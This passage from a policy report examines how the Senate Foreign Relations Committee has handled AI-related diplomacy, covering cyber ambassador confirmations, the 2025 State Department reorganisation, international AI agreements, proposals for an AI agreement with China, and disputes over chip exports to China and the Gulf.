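Risch and Shaheen again proposed a joint act for the following year. The Senate's defense bill, as reproduced by the bill-tracking site BillSponsor, had four divisions, none of them for the State Department, so the two senators offered their text as an amendment. When AFSA briefed its members on 4 August 2026, the Senate had not yet debated the defense bill or adopted the package of amendments that contained their text.

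The provisions AFSA highlighted concern staff rather than AI policy. One would reserve 8 to 10 percent of the department's personnel at any time for long-term training, which could give diplomats time to learn about technology. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved an amendment limiting the use of AI in personnel decisions without human oversight. AFSA expected the House committee's amendments to be part of negotiations over the final defense bill. It also warned that new duties without added funding would cause delays.

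### Three nominees, two kinds of vote

Fick had the easiest path to confirmation. The Record's *Senate committee advances Fick nomination as State Department’s top cyber diplomat* reported that the committee advanced him in 2022 by a bipartisan voice vote. The full Senate also confirmed him by voice vote that September, so individual senators' votes were not recorded. He became the department's first ambassador for cyberspace before Congress had written his bureau into law.

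The Senate confirmed Jacob Helberg, Trump's nominee for under secretary for economic growth, energy and the environment, on 7 October 2025. The vote was 51 to 47 and covered a package of 107 nominees. Republicans had recently changed Senate practice so that a simple majority could confirm many nominees at once. Helberg had advised the software company Palantir and helped found a forum that brings technology executives together with members of Congress. He went on to lead Pax Silica, the supply chain initiative that Rubio cited to the committee in 2026.

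The post of cyber ambassador stayed empty for more than 18 months after Fick left in January 2025. Trump nominated Adam Cassady, a senior official at the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, in March 2026. In his opening statement to the committee on 16 April (Cassady, 2026, *Statement of Adam Cassady*), he credited American leadership in technology largely to free enterprise and told senators that undersea cables, chips and satellites were now as strategically important as sea lanes were in earlier eras.

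Matishak's *Trump's cyber ambassador nominee advances to full Senate vote* reports that senators asked Cassady one question, about the administration's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced AI processors to China. Cassady said he had not received classified briefings on many of the issues and did not yet have "a strong point of view", but would "very, very quickly develop one". Shaheen hoped he would, and said briefings had suggested that the chips would give China's industry a "real jump start".

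The committee voted on Cassady alone later that month and approved him by 17 votes to 5. Its Democrats split evenly, with Shaheen and four others supporting him and five opposing him. The Senate confirmed him on 7 August, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Confirms Adam Cassady as State’s Cyber Ambassador*. That vote, 51 to 47, covered a package of more than 70 nominees, so it is weak evidence of what senators thought of Cassady himself.

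Adam Cassady's committee hearing was the main chance to get commitments from him before he took over the State Department's cyberspace bureau. Nobody asked how he would work with the other offices that had inherited the bureau's responsibilities, or who would represent the United States in talks on AI. Nextgov's *Senate confirms Adam Cassady to run State Department cyberspace bureau* (2026) described his responsibilities as "not entirely clear" even after his confirmation.

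### The 2025 reorganisation

Rubio announced a reorganisation of the whole department in April 2025. He argued that it had become bloated and too bureaucratic to conduct diplomacy in an era of great-power competition. His plan cut the number of offices from 734 to 602 and gave more responsibility to embassies and regional bureaus. In July the department dismissed more than 1,300 employees in the United States.

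The department divided the cyber bureau's work among three offices and cut its staff. A new Bureau of Emerging Threats, which reports to the under secretary for arms control, deals with hostile uses of AI and other technologies, including cyber operations. The remaining cyber bureau was placed under the under secretary for economic affairs, the post Helberg later filled. The new structure has no separate office for the technology envoy. Removing that office ended one overlap that officials had described to government auditors, but dividing the cyber bureau created new boundaries between security and economic policy.

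In January 2021, the Government Accountability Office warned about such a division in an earlier State Department proposal, which would have created a cybersecurity bureau while leaving work on the digital economy elsewhere. It found that the department had not demonstrated that it used data or evidence to develop the proposal, and so had little assurance that the structure would help it set priorities and use resources well. This did not prove that a combined bureau would work better. Love-Grayer testified in 2025 that the combined bureau also had trouble defining its role and hiring experts.

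Risch supported Rubio's plan as a way to prepare the department for current threats. Shaheen said any changes had to take account of the harm they might do to American security, and warned that China and Russia would take the United States' place if it withdrew. She and other Democrats also opposed the July dismissals. The committee's Republican majority did not try to reverse the reorganisation through legislation.

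The 2022 statute gave opponents only limited help. It required a cyber bureau with a Senate-confirmed head, and the department kept a bureau of that name. The ambassador's post required by the law was vacant for a long time, but the committee could not nominate anyone to fill it. The law also allowed the secretary to change the bureau's place in the hierarchy. Congress had protected the bureau's existence better than its staff or its authority over a unified policy. Matishak wrote in *US cyber ambassador nominee Cassady confirmed in Senate* that it was uncertain how much influence the new ambassador would have.

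Risch and Shaheen sought more warning of later cuts through the September 2025 amendment. It would have required notice to Congress at least 90 days before substantial staff reductions at embassies and other posts in countries where China or Russia also had diplomats. The secretary would have had to certify that the cuts would not damage America's ability to compete with those two countries. The Foreign Service Journal reports that the enacted law includes a section on notice of staff reductions at such posts. That section applies to staff abroad, whereas the cuts to the cyber bureau were largely in Washington.

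### Disinformation and development work

The Global Engagement Center, the State Department office that countered foreign propaganda and disinformation, lost its legal authority in December 2024 when Congress did not renew it. Many Republicans accused it of encouraging the censorship of Americans, which its defenders denied. Rubio closed its smaller successor in April 2025. A 2023 State authorization bill had listed a task force on influence operations that use AI. By 2025, the committee's leaders were trying to find out what capacity remained. In their amendment, Risch and Shaheen sought a new strategy against foreign manipulation within 90 days and a report on what the department had preserved. They also sought safeguards to protect free speech and prevent grants to partisan groups.

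The US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most American foreign aid, had promoted responsible AI in poorer countries, including through a 2022 action plan and a 2024 guide to using AI in development. In July 2025 the Trump administration shut down USAID's aid operations and moved the remaining programmes to the State Department. Shaheen and other Democrats objected. Congress had not voted to abolish the agency, but a year later the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amendment that would let the secretary of state abolish it and transfer its functions to the department. The American Foreign Service Association (AFSA) was trying to keep the amendment out of the final defense bill, on which the leaders of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee would have a say.

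## International agreements and chip exports: letters, reports and proposals

Among the main international AI agreements and talks since 2023, only one is a treaty, and no president has sent it to the Senate.

| Date | Agreement or talks | US position | Legal form | Sent to the Senate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023 | Declaration on responsible military use of AI | Wrote it; other states could join from November | Political commitment | No |
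| Oct 2023 | G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | Endorsed | Voluntary code for companies | No |
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley summit declaration | Endorsed, as did China | Political commitment | No |
| Mar 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution on safe AI | Proposed it | Non-binding resolution | No |
| May 2024 | Geneva talks with China | Took part | Talks only | No text |
| May 2024 | Seoul summit declaration | Endorsed | Political commitment | No |
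| Sept 2024 | Council of Europe AI convention | Signed | Treaty | No |
| Sept 2024 | Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI | Founded it with eight technology companies | Public-private partnership | No |
| Nov 2024 | Biden and Xi statement on nuclear decisions | Joined | Political commitment | No |
| Feb 2025 | Paris summit statement | Refused to sign | Political commitment | No |
| Feb 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | Endorsed | Political commitment | No |
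| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | Agreed to discuss AI | Talks only | No text |
| Sept 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | Announced an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Announcement | No |
| Nov 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Reported agreement on human involvement in military decisions | Spoken understanding | No text |

The three meetings of 2026 produced little in writing. Axios reported the September announcement in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the November understanding, but no written statement released after the talks included it, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026).

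### Why presidents have not needed the Senate

Presidents have mostly chosen forms of agreement that don't need a Senate vote. A declaration is quicker to negotiate than a treaty and can also be aimed at companies. The G7 code, for example, asks AI developers to test their models for dangerous abilities and publish the models' limitations.

A president can use the same freedom to change course alone. The Trump administration refused to sign the Paris statement in February 2025, when Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation. A year later the administration endorsed the New Delhi declaration. In September 2026 Trump told the United Nations that he rejected a global body to govern AI, according to Enikos (2026), a Greek news site summarising a report by Politico.

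Since September 2023 the State Department has had to send Congress, including the committee, the texts of each month's new international agreements, along with non-binding ones likely to have a significant effect on foreign policy. The committee's chairman or ranking member can require the department to send another non-binding text by requesting it in writing. Senators can then question officials about these texts, though usually after the president has accepted them.

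### The Council of Europe convention

The treaty in the table comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. The United States is an observer there and helped negotiate the text. The Biden administration, Britain and the EU all signed it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature.

Governments that join the convention must keep their own use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess the risks of AI systems, consider whether to ban some uses, and give people a way to complain when a system significantly affects their rights. The convention does not cover national defence, exempts activities that protect national security, and largely leaves out research on systems not yet in use.

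The convention's rules are looser for private companies. Each government can either apply the convention's obligations to them or take other measures towards the same aims. This choice was a compromise with the United States, which had wanted the treaty to cover only the public sector. Members report to each other on what they have done, but the convention sets up no court to punish a government that does too little. It would therefore legally bind the United States but let its government decide much of what to change.

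The United States has signed the convention but is not a party to it. Biden left office without submitting it to the Senate, and Trump has not submitted it either. If a president did, it would have to pass through the committee and then win a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Senators would have less room than usual to adjust the terms, because the convention permits only one reservation, for countries with federal systems.

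The Senate has approved an earlier technology treaty from the same organisation, the Convention on Cybercrime. The United States signed it in November 2001, George W. Bush submitted it to the Senate two years later, and the Senate consented in August 2006. A similar outcome for the AI convention looks unlikely under Trump, who withdrew the United States from more than 60 international organisations in January 2026, according to a report by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee minority (2026).

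Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote in a letter that Democrats could hold as many as 56 seats in the new Senate (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). With every senator voting, they would still need at least 11 Republicans to reach the two-thirds majority required to approve a treaty.

### Van Hollen's letter on an agreement with China

Van Hollen wrote to Trump on 23 September 2026, the day before the Washington summit, and 16 other Democratic senators signed. They asked Trump to raise AI with Xi in person and to seek a formal agreement on how the two countries develop, test and use the most advanced models. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* quotes their list of subjects for the talks:

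- standards for developing and testing models
- oversight and monitoring of models
- human control over autonomous systems
- "technological verification of any agreed upon terms"

The senators also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced AI, as part of an effort to prevent its use in cyberattacks and biological weapons. According to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), they considered existing safeguards in both countries insufficient. American companies took part in voluntary testing before releasing advanced models. China reportedly required testing and registration for some applications, but the senators were unsure how consistently it applied those rules. They did not want to delay domestic safeguards until a deal was reached.

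IANS named five of the 17 signers: Van Hollen and Tammy Duckworth of Illinois, who sit on the committee, and Maria Cantwell, Elizabeth Warren and Ben Ray Luján. No Republican signed, so the letter represents the view of a group of Democrats, not of the committee. Five days earlier, Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs had led a similar appeal in the House, published in the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026).

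Risch had raised doubts at the 2023 hearing about whether China would keep such an agreement. A week before the summit, PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reported that each government saw the other as the obstacle.

Republicans on the committee have mostly preferred to deny China AI hardware, a policy that does not depend on Chinese promises. Senator Ricketts said that a world in which China dominated AI would be "very bad" for everyone (Office of Senator Ricketts, *Ricketts on Combatting Communist China in the AI Race*, 2026). Steve Daines of Montana, another Republican member, was friendlier to the Trump-Xi summit and praised the two leaders for working constructively, but he still wanted America to keep its lead (IANS, *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash*, 2026). Daines thought the United States was ahead in its best models' abilities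 but behind in putting AI to use. If he is right, a pause could preserve the American lead in models if both sides kept it, but the United States could lose that lead if China secretly broke it.

Van Hollen and his colleagues answered the doubt by pointing out that the United States and the Soviet Union also distrusted each other, but reached nuclear arms agreements that included ways to check compliance. The comparison shows that rivals can make a verifiable deal without trust, but it leaves open how to verify one on AI. Inspectors could count missiles and watch their destruction, whereas a developer can copy a model's software or train a new model out of sight. Large data centres and their chips are easier to find, so a workable agreement might have to limit or monitor them.

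The Senate voted on the main nuclear treaties, including the 1987 agreement that eliminated intermediate-range missiles, which it approved 93 to 5. Van Hollen's group called for a "formal agreement" but did not specify a treaty, so Trump could grant the request without giving the committee a vote.

Although the letter is good evidence of what its signers wanted, it does little to show that they changed anything. They mentioned press reports that the administration already planned to discuss AI with Xi, so the dialogue announced after the summit might well have happened without the letter. The announcement also fell short of their request for testing standards, verification and a possible pause. Van Hollen may soon have more power over the Senate's agenda, since Hickenlooper addressed his letter on the race for majority leader to him and to Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer. Hickenlooper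 urged the next leader to consider a select committee on AI, which would join the bodies that already share responsibility for AI.

### Chip sales to China

Committee Democrats were more united on chips than on a pause. In a joint statement after the Beijing summit of May 2026, all ten welcomed talks on keeping the most advanced models away from non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, and asked for a briefing. But they warned that such talks must not become "a Trojan Horse for technological surrender". MeriTalk had expected both AI policy and the chip trade to come up in Beijing, so a bargain between the two was at least conceivable.

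By then members had spent almost a year protesting chip sales. In July 2025 Coons and senior Democrats from other committees expressed "grave concern" to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about renewed sales, according to the Office of Senator Warner's *Top Senate Democrats Sound Alarm on Administration's Decision* (2025). Trump allowed Nvidia and its competitor AMD to sell chips to China in exchange for a fee. Shaheen joined the group's next letter, announced in August in the Office of Senator Warner's *Top Senate Democrats Warn Trump AI Chip Deal with China* (2025).

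Coons, Jeff Merkley, Jacky Rosen and Schatz, all members of the committee, signed another letter in October, before Trump met Xi in South Korea. Senate Democrats released the letter and, in the headline, called on Trump not to use AI chips as a bargaining chip. Nextgov's *Dem senators take umbrage with new China tech trade* (2025) reports that the administration then suspended some export controls as part of a trade deal in which China suspended its own controls on rare earth minerals. Merkley and Van Hollen signed a letter, released by the Office of Senator Wyden, asking the administration to restore the US controls.

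Coons also found Republican support. On 6 November 2025 he and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican who is not on the committee, presented a resolution on preserving American "primacy in artificial intelligence" and restricting access to the chips needed for the most advanced models. Such resolutions express an opinion and do not bind the president. Trump had said days earlier that he would not let China buy Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* (2025). On 8 December he announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which was less advanced than its newest chips but well above what the earlier rules had allowed. In May 2026 Coons led another resolution with Ricketts, on China more broadly. Sixteen senators backed it, according to the Office of Senator Coons' *ICYMI* (2026).

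The committee's Democratic staff argued against the H200 decision in their minority report of 10 March 2026. They wrote that the chips were reportedly up to thirteen times more powerful than those China could previously obtain, and that China's military wanted AI to speed up its analysis and command. They also argued that selling the chips could help China create companies and jobs in the new industries that advanced chips support, such as drug discovery and automated manufacturing.

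The staff's evidence was mixed. They noted that Chinese companies had already built competitive, cheaper models with older chips. Better chips might let those companies go further, but their progress also suggests that controls had held China back less than supporters hoped. The staff acknowledged that the Commerce Department's rule contained some safeguards. They drew on interviews, travel and published sources, but took the figure for the chips' power from an outside analyst rather than their own testing.

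The minority report reprints Trump's argument that the sales would support American jobs and manufacturing while the government took 25 percent of the proceeds. Sales would go only to approved customers, and the deal excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. Trump said Biden's rules had forced companies to spend billions on weakened products "that nobody wanted". The White House told Roll Call that its controls were the most rigorous in modern history (*AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026).

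The administration granted H200 licences in May 2026, and in the second quarter Nvidia earned less than 1 percent of its data centre revenue from H200 sales in China. These small early sales weaken both the fear that large numbers of the chips would quickly reach China and the claim that selling them would do much for American workers or taxpayers.

### The MATCH Act

Ricketts introduced the MATCH Act with Risch, Schumer and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat. It concerns chipmaking machines, especially "chokepoint" equipment that China cannot build for itself, rather than finished chips. The Commerce and State departments would first ask allied governments to adopt controls like the American ones. If an ally did not, the United States would apply its own export rules to that country's companies.

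The second step gives American diplomats a threat to bargain with, but it is also why allies dislike the bill. The Dutch government objected on behalf of ASML, which makes the deep ultraviolet lithography machines used to produce AI chips. American technology companies also lobbied against the bill. China said that this and similar bills would disrupt global chip supply chains.

The MATCH Act has come closer to becoming law than the other chip proposals committee members have led. By September 2026, Republican leaders had agreed to include it in the package of amendments to the annual defense bill, along with Cotton's bill to require location tracking on advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a similar tracking bill 42–0. That June, Feith (2026) had made the case for export controls to the Senate Banking Committee in *AI and the American Dream*. The defense bill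 was then delayed until after the November elections, and Democrats used Xi's visit to demand votes.

### The Gulf chip deals

Trump also agreed in 2025 to relax limits on chip exports to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which promised large investments in the United States. The administration said the deals would strengthen the two partnerships and ensure that the world's AI ran on American technology. Coons and Van Hollen joined six other senators, led by Schumer and Warren, in asking Lutnick and Rubio to reconsider, according to a press release by Senate Democrats.

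The minority report's first main concern was that Chinese companies might gain access to the chips. G42, a large Emirati AI company, had a long relationship with the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. G42 said it had got rid of its Chinese technology, but the staff complained that the White House had not described any specific protections. The other main concern was that exporting hundreds of thousands of chips a year could slow the building of data centres in America. Whether that happens depends on how many chips manufacturers can make, which the report does not estimate.

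The staff also pointed to a possible conflict of interest. Shortly before the negotiations with the UAE, an investment firm linked to the country's leaders had paid nearly $500 million for almost half of World Liberty, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The timing is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the investment affected the terms of the chip deal.

### Nuclear launch and verification

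Some members wanted Congress to set limits on AI itself. Merkley cosponsored the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, which Edward Markey of Massachusetts introduced in April 2023, after leaving the committee. The bill, which did not pass, would have banned spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon, or choose its target, without meaningful human control. In December 2024, a month after Biden and Xi's statement on nuclear decisions, the annual defense bill made it American policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders, but it did not ban spending as Markey's bill would have.

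Young worked on AI mainly outside the committee. He, Schumer and two other senators ran nine private forums with technology executives, researchers and advocates in late 2023, then published a roadmap for Senate legislation in May 2024. In it, they asked other committees to work out when, if ever, powerful AI systems should face export controls, and whether advanced chips could have built-in security features. Cotton's tracking bill follows the second idea. The roadmap had no legal force, and the committees still had to draft the legislation.

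The proposal most relevant to Van Hollen's letter came a year earlier from Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. In September 2025 he introduced H.R. 5300, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Department of State Policy Provisions Act* (2025), which included a "study on geopolitical strategies and verification frameworks for advanced artificial intelligence". The bill listed the study twice, as section 414 under international security and as section 505 under economic affairs. The Congressional Research Service did not list the study among the AI provisions it found in the State Department part of the defense bill that Trump signed that December. When Van Hollen asked for technological verification nine months later, that law had not instructed the department to study how it might work.
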